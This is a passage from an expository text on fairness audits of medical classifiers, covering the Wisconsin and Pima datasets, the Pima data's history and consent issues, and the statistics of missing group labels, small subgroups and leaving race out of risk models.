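Automatic checks can make the same mistake. *FanFAIR* (Gallese, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of that name that scores datasets for fairness by combining six features into one percentage.

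| Feature | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Balance | Whether each diagnosis has a similar number of cases |
| Numerosity | The number of rows per column, with full marks from ten upwards |
| Unevenness | The share of outliers |
| Incompleteness | The share of blank cells |
| Compliance | The user's yes-or-no answers on five legal and ethical areas |
| Quality | The user's own rating of the data |

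The Wisconsin Diagnostic file scored 70%, which Gallese and colleagues say would make it "rather suitable for research". None of the six features requires information about who the patients were. "Balance" here compares the 212 malignant cases with the 357 benign ones, so it would be the same if every patient were White.

The measure of incompleteness can even penalise a dataset for including demographic information. With $S$ rows and $D$ columns of measurements, FanFAIR calculates

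$$\text{incompleteness} = \frac{\text{number of blank cells}}{S \times D}$$

The Diagnostic file has no blank cells, so its incompleteness is zero. If the hospital found the ages of 284 patients and added an age column, the other 285 entries would be blank, and incompleteness would rise to 1.6% (285 of 17,639 cells). The dataset would look worse on this measure, even though an auditor could now compare age groups among half the patients.

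Gallese and colleagues gave the dataset 4 out of 5 for compliance, largely on the assumption that the hospital had handled consent, data protection and ethical review. They found no information about any of these, which didn't surprise them in such an old dataset. The metadata supported the mark in only one of the five areas, copyright, because the repository names a licence.

The metadata that Gallese and colleagues quote also come from the other Wisconsin file. The sentence "Samples arrive periodically as Dr. Wolberg reports his clinical cases" describes the Original file's 699 cases, while the paper's link and its counts of benign and malignant cases belong to the Diagnostic file. They attribute the sentence to the "original version" of the dataset, but the two files are separate datasets with different numbers of cases and different measurements. The mix-up is easy to make because the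 UCI Machine Learning Repository also offers the Diagnostic data on the Original file's page. It probably didn't affect the score, because neither description mentions consent. But a reader who applied the Original description's batch dates of 1989 to 1991 to the Diagnostic cases would be using dates that the Diagnostic description doesn't support.

FanFAIR scored a second dataset, made up of voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease, at 65%. Its 195 rows come from only 31 people, so it has far fewer than 195 independent cases. Gallese and colleagues point out that the program can't detect this from the data.

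They acknowledge the limits of the scores and present them as a demonstration of the method, not as a verdict on either dataset. They also plan a version that checks whether a dataset is balanced by attributes such as age and gender, in columns the user specifies. The Diagnostic file has no columns for such attributes.

### The study behind the Pima data

The origin of the Pima data is much better documented, though mostly outside the dataset. The people scientists call Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People, and many live in the Gila River Indian Community, a reservation near Phoenix. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces how their medical records became a standard test for algorithms.

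The Akimel O'odham farmed with irrigation canals for centuries, until non-Native farmers upstream diverted the Gila River in the 1870s and 1880s. Famine followed, and the government supplied canned and processed food. At the start of the twentieth century, an anthropologist reported only one case of diabetes in the population. By 1990, researchers were calling its rate of type 2 diabetes the highest recorded in any geographically defined population. Members of the community have blamed the loss of farming and the change in diet. Some scientists favoured the disputed "thrifty genotype" hypothesis, which holds that past famines left people with genes that helped them survive on little food.

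Federal researchers found the diabetes among the Pima by accident, during a 1963 arthritis survey. Two years later, the institute now called the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases began a study that invited every resident of the reservation aged five or over to an examination about every two years. According to Radin, the institute planned to run the study for ten years but continued it for more than forty. In 1996, one of the institute's scientists reported that well over 90% of the people on the reservation had taken part at least once.

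In 1988, researchers from the US National Institutes of Health and Johns Hopkins University used some of these records to test ADAP, an early neural network. They chose the population partly because it had been under continuous study since 1965 and because the World Health Organization had standardised the criteria for diabetes. According to Radin, they also valued the reservation's boundaries, which made it easy to define who belonged to the population.

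The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990) contains the 768 cases from this experiment. A woman counted as having diabetes if any of the study's examinations found that her blood glucose reached 200 milligrams per decilitre two hours after a test dose of glucose, or if her doctors found the disease during routine care. By this definition, 268 of the women had diabetes and 500 did not.

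ADAP's task was to forecast which women would develop diabetes within five years. The outcome column therefore records a later diagnosis, so a classifier trained on the file predicts future diabetes rather than detecting existing diabetes, although many users treat the two as the same.

The researchers trained ADAP on 576 cases and tested it on the other 192. It gave each woman a score between 0 and 1, and with a threshold of 0.448 its sensitivity and specificity were both 76%. If 35% of the test cases had diabetes, as in the whole file, the sensitivity was calculated from only about 67 women, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 86%.

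Vincent Sigillito of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory donated the file to the repository in Irvine in May 1990. David Aha, who had started the repository as a graduate student, told Radin that people liked the data because it was a manageable size and came as a simple table. The repository no longer seems to offer the file, according to *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation for the copy in the R package mlbench. New users have to rely on copies such as mlbench's or those on Kaggle.

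### Zeros in place of measurements

The eight measurements are the number of pregnancies, glucose, diastolic blood pressure, the thickness of a skin fold on the upper arm, insulin, body mass index, age and a "diabetes pedigree function". The last summarises how many of a woman's relatives had diabetes and how closely they were related to her.

The Pima documentation from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases lists missing values as "None". Every cell is filled, as in the Wisconsin Diagnostic file, but some of the Pima values are impossible. Some women are recorded as having a blood pressure or body mass index of zero. mlbench offers a corrected copy that marks zeros as missing in five columns: glucose, blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin and body mass index. It leaves the zeros in the pregnancy column, where they are plausible.

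FanFAIR would give the uncorrected Pima file a perfect mark for completeness, because it relies on the user to first convert zeros that stand for missing values to blanks. A classifier trained on the uncorrected file treats a woman without an insulin test as someone with no insulin in her blood. The averages in the documentation also include these zeros, so the mean insulin level given there, 79.8, is too low.

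The zeros can also distort a subgroup audit. If staff skipped the insulin test more often for older women, a classifier might do worse for them because it had less information about them. An auditor can compare the share of zeros in each age group and, if the shares differ, repeat the audit using only women with complete records.

### Comparing patients by age

Age is the only demographic attribute that varies in the Pima file. An auditor can check whether a classifier misses more future cases of diabetes among women in their twenties than among women over forty, but can't make the same comparison between women and men, or between Pima women and anyone else.

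In their review of fairness in medical AI, Chen and colleagues list two fairness audits of the Pima data. Those audits could compare demographic groups only by age.

Even age is difficult to audit with so few cases. In the tuberculosis example from Walston and colleagues, an audit needed about 139 diseased patients in each of two groups, or 278 in total. The Pima file has 268 women with diabetes, which would be slightly too few even if they were split evenly between two age groups and the auditor could test the classifier on all of them. With 192 test cases, as in the ADAP experiment, each group would have about 33 women with diabetes.

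Some of the women may also be related, since they come from one community and the study invited all of its residents. The file has no family identifier, so sisters may be split between the training and test sets, which would make the test less independent than it looks.

The wider study included men, but the 1988 researchers selected only women aged 21 or over. The published table also omits the examination dates, which the study's staff knew. The documentation mentions "several constraints" on the selection but specifies only sex, age and heritage. A researcher with access to the study's records could in principle compare women with men or earlier examinations with later ones.

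Fairness researchers in general have rarely used the Pima data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found nine datasets that appeared in ten or more of them. None of the nine was medical, and the three most popular concerned income, reoffending and credit.

German Credit, one of those three datasets, shows the risk of trusting column names. Many of the articles used it to compare women with men, although earlier documentation had shown that nobody can reliably recover sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues distinguish between information that the documentation lacks and information that exists but doesn't reach users. The Wisconsin patients' ages are in the first category, and the meaning of the Pima zeros is in the second. Users have known since at least the 1990s that these zeros stand for missing values,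 but the original documentation still says that nothing is missing.

### The Akimel O'odham and control over the data

The origin of the Pima file is far better documented than that of most public medical data, but knowing where data came from doesn't establish whether the people in it agreed to its later uses. Radin argues that the women's records became detached from the women themselves. Researchers collected the records to study diabetes, but others later used them for problems unrelated to medicine. Radin first heard of the dataset from a mathematician who was working on predicting manhole fires in New York and tested her algorithms on it.

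Radin compares this reuse with older patterns of settler colonialism, in which outsiders took resources from Indigenous communities and kept most of the benefit. The study taught researchers a great deal about diabetes. In the 1990s, participants received medical care, plus $50, free transport and a meal for each round of tests. But the National Institutes of Health didn't fund a large prevention programme involving the community until 1996, and by the turn of the century the rates of obesity and diabetes there had not noticeably fallen.

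Radin interviewed nobody from the community for her history. She asked in 2015, but its representatives did not reply, which she accepts as their right. Her account is strong evidence of how the data circulated, but it can't show what the women or their families think about the dataset.

The Gila River Indian Community's laws show more clearly what its government wants. In April 2009, its council voted 16 to 0 to adopt the *Medical and Health Care Research Ordinance*. The council recognised the value of medical research but found that some researchers had not respected the dignity of the people they studied. Radin links the ordinance partly to cases where researchers reused tissue from members of other Indigenous communities without consent.

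The ordinance requires a permit for all medical research on the reservation, explicitly including long-term studies of diabetes. Applicants have to explain who will own the data, how much control participants will have over how their data are used, and what say the community will have in future uses and publication. A review committee can withdraw a permit if the research changes. The community's court can impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 and permanently exclude offenders from the reservation.

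These questions address what happened to the Pima file, but the ordinance came 19 years after Sigillito donated it. The Gila River Indian Community also claims authority over research outside the reservation that uses materials the community owns or controls, but it can enforce that claim only as far as other law permits. The ordinance doesn't mention the file, and it is unclear whether it could apply to a table that has been public since 1990.

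A team that wanted to collect new data on the reservation, for instance to test a classifier on men, would need a permit. In its instructions to researchers, the Gila River Indian Community writes that it has "contributed much to the advancement of medicine" and expects collaborations to bring mutual benefit. Applicants can expect questions about that benefit and must pay a fee.

### Whether the files are only benchmarks

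The usual defence of both datasets is that they are only benchmarks, which let researchers compare algorithms on the same problem. The patients' race hardly matters to someone checking whether a new algorithm beats an old one before applying it to manhole fires.

The defence works as long as people draw conclusions only about algorithms. Even then, the files are so small that chance can determine which algorithm scores higher when the results are close. On the Diagnostic file, one percentage point of accuracy is about six patients. In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complained that the repository had encouraged dull papers reporting tiny improvements, as Aha recalled in an email that Radin cites.

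Some recent papers also draw conclusions about medicine. *Next-generation diabetes diagnosis and personalized diet-activity management*, published in January 2025, presents classifiers trained on the eight Pima columns, the best of which reached 97% accuracy. It proposes that they could work with electronic diagnostic devices in hospitals. The data cover only Pima women, but hospitals also treat men and people of other backgrounds. The paper describes the classifiers as diagnosing diabetes, although the data record whether a woman later developed it.

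Parvez and Mufti (2025), in *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models*, used the Pima file for external validation. They trained two models on 100,000 Kaggle records and tested them, without retraining, on the 768 women in the Pima file. The better model had an AUC of 0.995 on the Kaggle data and 0.990 on the Pima data. They concluded that this model was a "robust, transferable approach" to estimating diabetes risk, but called for further validation at several hospitals.

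That conclusion is much stronger than the test supports. Even if the result is correct, it shows only that the model worked in one group of women from one community. The result is also hard to believe, because the two datasets have little in common. The Kaggle records include smoking history, heart disease and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over several months, and the Pima records have none of these. Only age, body mass index and some form of glucose measurement appear in both. Parvez and Mufti write that they "harmonized" the Pima columns to the model's inputs, but a model that has lost several of its inputs should do noticeably worse. Near-perfect forecasts from so little information would be remarkable, given that ADAP, which was trained on Pima women, had a sensitivity and specificity of 76%.

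Nayak and Panicker are more careful. They describe the Diagnostic file as a benchmark, acknowledge that it lacks demographic data and urge caution in interpreting the clinical implications. They still conclude from experiments on six breast cancer datasets that AI may be a valuable tool to support diagnosis, and they suggest that using a variety of datasets reduces bias. Their experiments can't show whether it reduces bias across racial groups, because only one of the six datasets includes race, and the models trained on it predicted survival rather than diagnosis.

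A classifier's positive results can also be less reliable in a new population where the disease is less common. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* (Rogers, McCall and colleagues, 2025), a study led by US Food and Drug Administration researchers, notes that papers on the Pima data often overlook how common diabetes is among the Pima. It gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 40% of people have the disease, 75% of the positive results are correct. If 10% have it, only 33% are.

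The same calculation works for ADAP. If 349 of 1,000 women will develop diabetes, as in the Pima file, it would correctly flag 265 and wrongly flag 156, so 63% of its positive results would be correct. In a population where only 100 of them will, it would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag 216, so 26% would be correct. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 76%, which is optimistic, since both can change with the mix of patients.

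Rogers and colleagues also trained models on 2,468 participants in the Strong Heart Study, which recruited from 12 tribes in Arizona, Oklahoma and the Dakotas. For hypertension, which 38% of the participants had, one of the models reached an accuracy of 79% and a sensitivity of 65%. For peripheral artery disease, which 4% had, its accuracy rose to 96% but its sensitivity fell to 2%. A model that predicted that no one had the disease would also be right 96% of the time, so high accuracy can mean little when a disease is rare. The fall in sensitivity may not be due to prevalence alone, since the two diseases differ in other ways.

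An auditor could also use the Strong Heart Study to measure a classifier's sensitivity separately for men and women, which isn't possible with the Pima file. Of the study's participants with diabetes, 240 were men and 391 were women.

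## What a test without group labels leaves undetermined

Even without group labels, an auditor who knows a group's size can use the overall test result to work out the worst a classifier could have done in that group. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, missed 20 of 434 malignant tumours. If half of the 434 women with these tumours belonged to some group, ADNEX missed at most 20 of the group's 217 tumours, so its sensitivity there was at least about 0.91. If only 20 of the women belonged to the group, ADNEX could have missed all of their tumours.

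### What an overall figure implies about one group

Write $S$ for the overall sensitivity, $p$ for the group's share of the diseased patients, $s_B$ for the sensitivity in the group and $s_A$ for the sensitivity in everyone else. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$S = p\,s_B + (1-p)\,s_A \quad\text{so}\quad s_B = \frac{S-(1-p)\,s_A}{p}$$

The auditor knows $S$ and $p$ but not $s_A$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The group's sensitivity is lowest if $s_A=1$, when every missed patient belongs to the group, and highest if $s_A=0$. Since $s_B$ also has to lie between 0 and 1,

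$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{S-(1-p)}{p}\right) \le s_B \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{S}{p}\right)$$

Suppose a classifier finds 900 of 1,000 diseased patients, so that $S=0.90$.

| Group's share of the diseased ($p$) | Diseased patients in the group | Most the classifier could have missed | Lowest possible sensitivity | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 100 | 0.67 | 1 |
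| 0.50 | 500 | 100 | 0.80 | 1 |

The share of diseased patients missed in the group is at most the overall share missed divided by $p$. A high overall sensitivity therefore guarantees almost nothing about sensitivity in a small group, unless the overall figure is extremely high. With $S=0.99$, even a group with a tenth of the diseased patients has a sensitivity of at least 0.90. The same formula works for specificity, with healthy patients in place of diseased ones.

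Social scientists have used this "method of bounds" since the 1950s to study individuals when they have only neighbourhood totals. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version, which reduces to the formula above for a single neighbourhood, and describes the range between the limits as "frequently wide". The limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the totals, so no analysis of $S$ and $p$ alone can narrow the range.

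Equal sensitivity in both groups is always possible, since $s_A = s_B = S$ satisfies the equation. Totals can therefore give an upper bound on the disparity, but they cannot show that one exists.

Without group labels, differences in sensitivity between groups generally remain undetermined even with unlimited data, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. In a table that splits the diseased patients by group and by whether the classifier found them, the auditor knows the row and column totals but needs one more number to fill in the four cells. That paper and *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculate the possible range of differences using a second dataset that records the group.

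The formula requires the group's share of diseased patients, which can differ from its share of all patients. If a group makes up 30% of all patients but the disease is half as common in it as in the rest, it makes up about 18% of diseased patients, and its lowest possible sensitivity falls from 0.67 to 0.43.

How much the auditor can conclude therefore depends on the kind of gap in the data:

- If an attribute is absent, the hospital may still have published the group's share. A minimum is enough, because the lower limit rises with $p$. Knowing that the group makes up at least 20% of the diseased guarantees a sensitivity of at least 0.50 when $S=0.90$.
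- If an attribute is constant, $p=1$ for the one group in the data, and both limits equal $S$. For any other group $p=0$, the formula divides by zero, and the test implies nothing.
- If nobody can trace the data, $p$ is usually unknown as well. The limits are then 0 and 1, which the auditor knew before running the test.

A record of the collection site can narrow the range of possible sensitivities for a group, even without individual group labels. Suppose the 1,000 diseased patients came from two hospitals, 500 from each, and consider the group with 300 of those patients. The first hospital had 250 of the group's patients, and the classifier missed 20 diseased patients there. The second had the other 50, and the classifier missed 80 diseased patients there. The classifier can have missed at most 20 of the group's patients at the first hospital and 50 at the second, or 70 in all. This raises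 the lower bound on the group's sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.77.

Assumptions can narrow the range further. Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to compare vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans. They assumed that local conditions reinforce any difference between the parties' supporters, which narrowed the range for the difference by about 67%. They could check that assumption against a million individual records. An auditor could similarly assume that a classifier does no better in group B than elsewhere, which would cap the group's sensitivity at 0.90 in the example, but this assumes part of what the audit was supposed to find out.

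### When only some patients have a label

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data with no group labels from data with labels for only some people. Hospitals often have the second kind. In England, about 15% of emergency care records have no valid ethnicity, mostly because staff entered "Not Known" or "Not Stated", according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*.

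The easiest response is to drop the patients without a label, and fairness software has often encouraged this. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) found that the most common programs either deleted rows or columns with blanks or stopped with an error until the user had deleted them.

Whether deletion distorts an audit depends on why the labels are missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, which Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain using blood pressure readings. Applied to race labels, they are:

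- Missing completely at random: the patients without a label are a random subset of all patients. A computer fault that erased race entries at random would have this effect.
- Missing at random: the patients without a label may differ from the others, but other recorded information fully explains the differences. For example, staff may ask fewer emergency patients about their race, but choose whom to ask without regard to anything else that matters.
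- Missing not at random: differences remain even among patients who are alike in everything the dataset records. This happens if members of one group decline to answer more often than otherwise similar patients.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth admit, because such data can be missing in a very systematic way. Suppose a classifier detects disease in 95% of group B's diseased patients who came for a planned visit but only 65% of those who came as emergencies, perhaps because staff took the emergency X-rays in a hurry. Suppose also that staff recorded race much more often at planned visits.

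| Group B's diseased patients | Planned visits | Emergencies | Total found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race recorded | 95 of 100 | 13 of 20 | 108 of 120 | 0.90 |
| Race blank | 19 of 20 | 65 of 100 | 84 of 120 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 114 of 120 | 78 of 120 | 192 of 240 | 0.80 |

An auditor who drops the records with missing group labels reports a sensitivity of 0.90, when the true value is 0.80. If the classifier's sensitivity in another group is 0.90 at both kinds of visit, the audit finds no gap between the groups, although the true gap is 10 percentage points.

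The auditor can correct this if the labels really are missing at random. Nobody knows which of the unlabelled patients belong to group B, but the dataset does show that staff recorded race for five in six planned patients and one in six emergencies. If those rates are the same for every race, each labelled planned patient stands for 1.2 patients and each labelled emergency patient stands for 6:

$$\frac{95\times1.2 + 13\times6}{100\times1.2 + 20\times6} = \frac{192}{240} = 0.80$$

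The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 20 emergency patients. If the classifier had found one more of them, the result would have been 2.5 points higher. The weights would be wrong if group B's emergency patients declined to state their race more often than other emergency patients did.

An auditor can't determine from the dataset alone whether group labels are missing at random. A statistical test can show that labels are not missing completely at random, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found for blanks in three popular datasets. But no test can establish whether the gaps depend only on recorded data (missing at random) or also on the missing values (missing not at random), since that would require the missing values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth recommend arguing the point from knowledge of how the data came about, which is difficult when the source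 hospital is unknown.

An auditor who makes no assumptions about the missing group labels has to consider the extremes. Suppose the classifier detected 108 of the 120 diseased patients labelled as group B, and 516 of the 600 diseased patients with no group label. If all 84 unlabelled patients it missed belonged to group B and none of the 516 it detected did, the group's sensitivity would be 108 of 204, or 0.53. If all 516 belonged to group B and none of the 84 did, it would be 624 of 636, or 0.98.

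Deleting records without group labels distorts a group's measured sensitivity only if the classifier does better or worse on the group's labelled patients than on its unlabelled ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that deletion biases results unless values are missing completely at random, which is a sensible default but too strict for a sensitivity audit. If members of group B withhold their race twice as often as other people, for reasons unrelated to how easy their disease is to spot, the labels are missing not at random, but the sensitivity measured on the labelled members is still right, though based on fewer patients.

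### What happened when the missing labels arrived

Researchers can rarely check how missing labels affected a comparison, because the labels usually stay missing. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used dated records from more than 1,000 American primary care practices, which made this check possible. The study covered 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded. For more than 73% of them, it was recorded after a delay.

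They then reconstructed what an analyst would have seen right after the first quarter of 2018. At that point, 41% of the quarter's patients had no race on file, so a comparison by race would have left them out. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients seemed to have almost the same rate of hypertension. Three years later, with nearly all the labels in place, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 percentage points.

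The patients with late labels were older and sicker and visited their doctors more often, so they were not a random subset. Nationally, the errors were mostly modest, averaging 2.15 points across racial groups and health measures. They were larger for individual practices, where about 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

Gosciak and colleagues compared rates of diagnoses and tests, not a classifier's errors, and they excluded patients whose race was never recorded. Their results still show that missing entries can hide a real difference in ordinary medical data. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes a study of coronavirus infections with a similar result. Most differences between minority and White patients grew once the researchers accounted for missing race and ethnicity.

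Some auditors run their analysis both with and without the incomplete records. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) did this for a program that helps decide whether an insurer will approve treatment in advance. In its adjusted comparisons, dropping patients with "Unknown" entries had little effect on the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status, but made the results for race more variable, with wider confidence intervals. This check is useful, but agreement between the two analyses is weak reassurance, because the race of the "Unknown" patients is missing from both.

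### Experiments with deleting and filling in blanks

Blanks also occur in the measurements that a classifier uses, like the zeros in the Pima insulin column. Developers either delete the incomplete rows or fill the blanks with estimates, which is called imputation. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) tested how this choice affects fairness.

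They started with three complete datasets, on credit, income and reoffending, and removed values from one or two important columns in each. They set the rate of missing data at 50% and imitated each of the three mechanisms in turn. They then either deleted the incomplete rows or imputed the blanks with the column's most common value, a regression prediction, or values from the most similar people. They trained four types of classifier on the results and compared groups by sex, age or race, repeating the process 20 to 100 times.

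On average, deleting rows with missing values gave the smallest gaps between groups, while filling in those values with the most common value or with values from the most similar people gave the largest. The mechanism behind the missing values made little difference, which Bhatti and colleagues suggest may reassure practitioners, who usually can't determine it.

This should give little reassurance to an auditor with missing race labels. Bhatti and colleagues knew everyone's group and tested every classifier on complete data. They measured how deletion during training changes a classifier. The auditor in the example above deleted patients from the test, and the gap shrank because the audit had lost the patients whom the classifier served worst.

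The finding may not carry over to other training data either. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* cites earlier studies that found the opposite, that filling blanks with the column's average gave fairer results than deletion. But in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) proved that imputation can worsen the best achievable combination of fairness and accuracy, because it erases the fact that a value was missing. If doctors order an insulin test only when they suspect a problem, a missing result suggests that they didn't suspect one. Feng and colleagues found that adding a column to mark the blanks gave consistently better results than imputation alone.

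### Small groups

Complete and correct labels don't help much if a group has few diseased patients. Suppose a classifier finds 18 of 20, a sensitivity of 0.90. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with this result. Wilson's formula, which works well for small numbers, is

$$\frac{\hat{s}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

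Here $\hat{s}=0.90$ is the observed sensitivity, $n=20$ is the number of diseased patients, and $z=1.96$ gives a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.70 to 0.97, so the classifier may be missing anywhere from about 3% to 30% of the group's diseased patients. If the classifier had detected 180 of 200 diseased patients, the interval would be 0.85 to 0.93, which is still about a third as wide.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})/n}$, fails here. It gives an upper limit of 1.03 for 18 of 20 and an interval of zero width for 20 of 20, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect. Wilson's lower limit for 20 of 20 is 0.84.

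If a group makes up 1% of a dataset and 10% of its members have the disease, the dataset needs 20,000 patients to include even 20 diseased patients from that group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that when a subgroup has only a few people, there may be no possible result that would count as evidence of a disparity. Suppose a classifier normally finds 70% of diseased patients, but a group has only two and the classifier misses both. That is the worst possible result, yet with no disparity it would still happen by chance 9% of the time ($0.3 \times 0.3$), which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

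### Combinations of attributes

Auditors often compare women with men and then one racial group with another, which can hide problems in particular combinations of sex and race. In this example, each of the four combinations has the same number of diseased patients.

| Sensitivity | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Men | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Both sexes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

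The audit finds no gap by sex or by race, although the classifier misses nine times as many women in group B as in group A.

Checking every combination solves this but produces very small groups. If half of 1,000 diseased patients are women, a tenth belong to group B and a quarter are over 75, and these attributes are unrelated, only about 12 will be women over 75 in group B. If the classifier detects the disease in 11 of those 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.65 to 0.99. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity the auditor is trying to measure.

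More comparisons also mean more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can reduce this risk with a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more of the real gaps.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) defines fairness across many subgroups at once but excludes those below a chosen size, so a classifier can satisfy the definition while failing everyone in the excluded groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals, which at least show how uncertain the results for small groups are.

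*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If the confidence interval puts a group's sensitivity 5 to 25 points below everyone else's, the score is 5 points. If the interval runs from 30 points lower to 2 points higher, the score is zero, though the second group may well be worse off. A reader who takes zero to mean "fair" will be wrong most often about the smallest groups.

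Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications on fairness in diagnostic AI and notes that such studies often report subgroup sizes and uncertainty incompletely. On a ten-item checklist of what a fairness study should report, the publications averaged 4.6. The review excluded studies that didn't report results by group, so medical AI studies in general would probably score lower.

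### From "no disparity was found" to "the classifier is fair"

An audit that finds no disparity is hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, explain that the same result can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit looked in the wrong place, or that the group was too small. They built artificial patient data with known disparities for 16 diseases and audited it by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and housing. The size of the gap for a characteristic had a correlation of 0.56 with how often that characteristic produced a significant result. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one that the data could have revealed. Statistical significance thus reflected the amount of data as well as the size of the disparity.

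Failing to find a disparity does not rule out an important one. To do that, an auditor has to decide how large a gap would matter, say 5 percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. Suppose the classifier finds 810 of 900 diseased patients in group A and 18 of 20 in group B. The observed sensitivities are identical, but the interval for the gap runs from about 20 points worse for group B to 8 points better. Even with identical sensitivities, the audit would need about 280 diseased patients in each group to bring the interval within 5 points of zero.

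The step from "no disparity was found" to "the classifier is fair" depends on at least eight premises.

| Premise | A situation in which it fails | What the auditor can still report |
|---|---|---|
| The data record each patient's group | Race is absent from the Wisconsin files | Overall results, plus limits for a group if its share of the diseased is known |
| The data include at least two groups | Everyone in the diabetes file is Pima | Results for that one group |
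| Labelled patients represent the unlabelled members of their group | Staff record race less often for patients whose disease is harder to spot | Results for labelled patients, or weighted results if other columns explain the blanks |
| Each group has enough diseased and healthy patients | One group has 20 diseased patients | A confidence interval |
| The audit compared the right groups | The classifier fails women in group B, but the audit looked at sex and race separately | The size of any gap by sex or by race alone |
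| The recorded diagnoses are equally reliable in every group | Doctors overlooked the disease more often in one group | How often the classifier agreed with the doctors |
| The tested patients resemble those on whom hospitals will use the classifier | Nobody can trace where the data came from | Results for that file only |
| Equality on the chosen measure is enough for fairness | Sensitivity is equal but calibration is not | Equality on that measure |

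The Wisconsin files cannot show whether a classifier performs differently across racial groups, because they don't record race. The Pima file cannot show a difference between Pima and non-Pima women, because it includes only Pima women. A finding of "no disparity" in either case is therefore not evidence about fairness, and a better classifier or a more sophisticated test would not change that.

More or better data could fix the problems with the first seven premises, but the last is a judgement about what patients are owed. A classifier that misses 40% of the diseased patients in every group has equal sensitivity across groups, but few people would say it treats any group well.

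## What audits find when the labels exist

Some datasets record patients' race and sex, and auditors have used them to test whether a classifier that receives neither can still treat groups differently. A developer whose data lack these labels might argue that it can't, and that their absence therefore hardly matters.

A classifier's error rates can differ between groups even when race and sex are not among its inputs. Two patients with identical inputs get the same result whatever their race, but an audit compares the error rates of whole groups. The inputs may contain information about race or sex even though nobody entered either as a column. Even if they don't, the same inputs can mean a higher risk of disease in one group than in another, and a prediction that is right on average is then too low for the first group and too high for the second.

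### Leaving race out of a risk model

The most direct test is to remove race from a model that uses it. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, using a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether she needs extra scans. The model predicts future advanced cancer rather than diagnosing it, but the argument about leaving race out applies equally. The study covered 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. The results below are for those screened every year.

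| | Model with race and ethnicity | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cancers divided by actual cancers, Black women | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Predicted cancers divided by actual cancers, Asian women | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had rated at intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer whom the model had rated at intermediate or high risk | 6.1% | 16.7% |
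| AUC for all women | 0.682 | 0.677 |

Without race, the model predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers among Black women than actually occurred. The AUC barely moved, so a developer who looked only at that would have thought the change harmless. (The ratios of exactly 1.00 are less impressive than they look. A standard regression model with a term for each group reproduces each group's total on the data used to fit it.)

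Including race would also lead some Black women to have unnecessary scans. The model with race rated 58.5% of all Black women at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without it, and most of these women will never develop advanced breast cancer.

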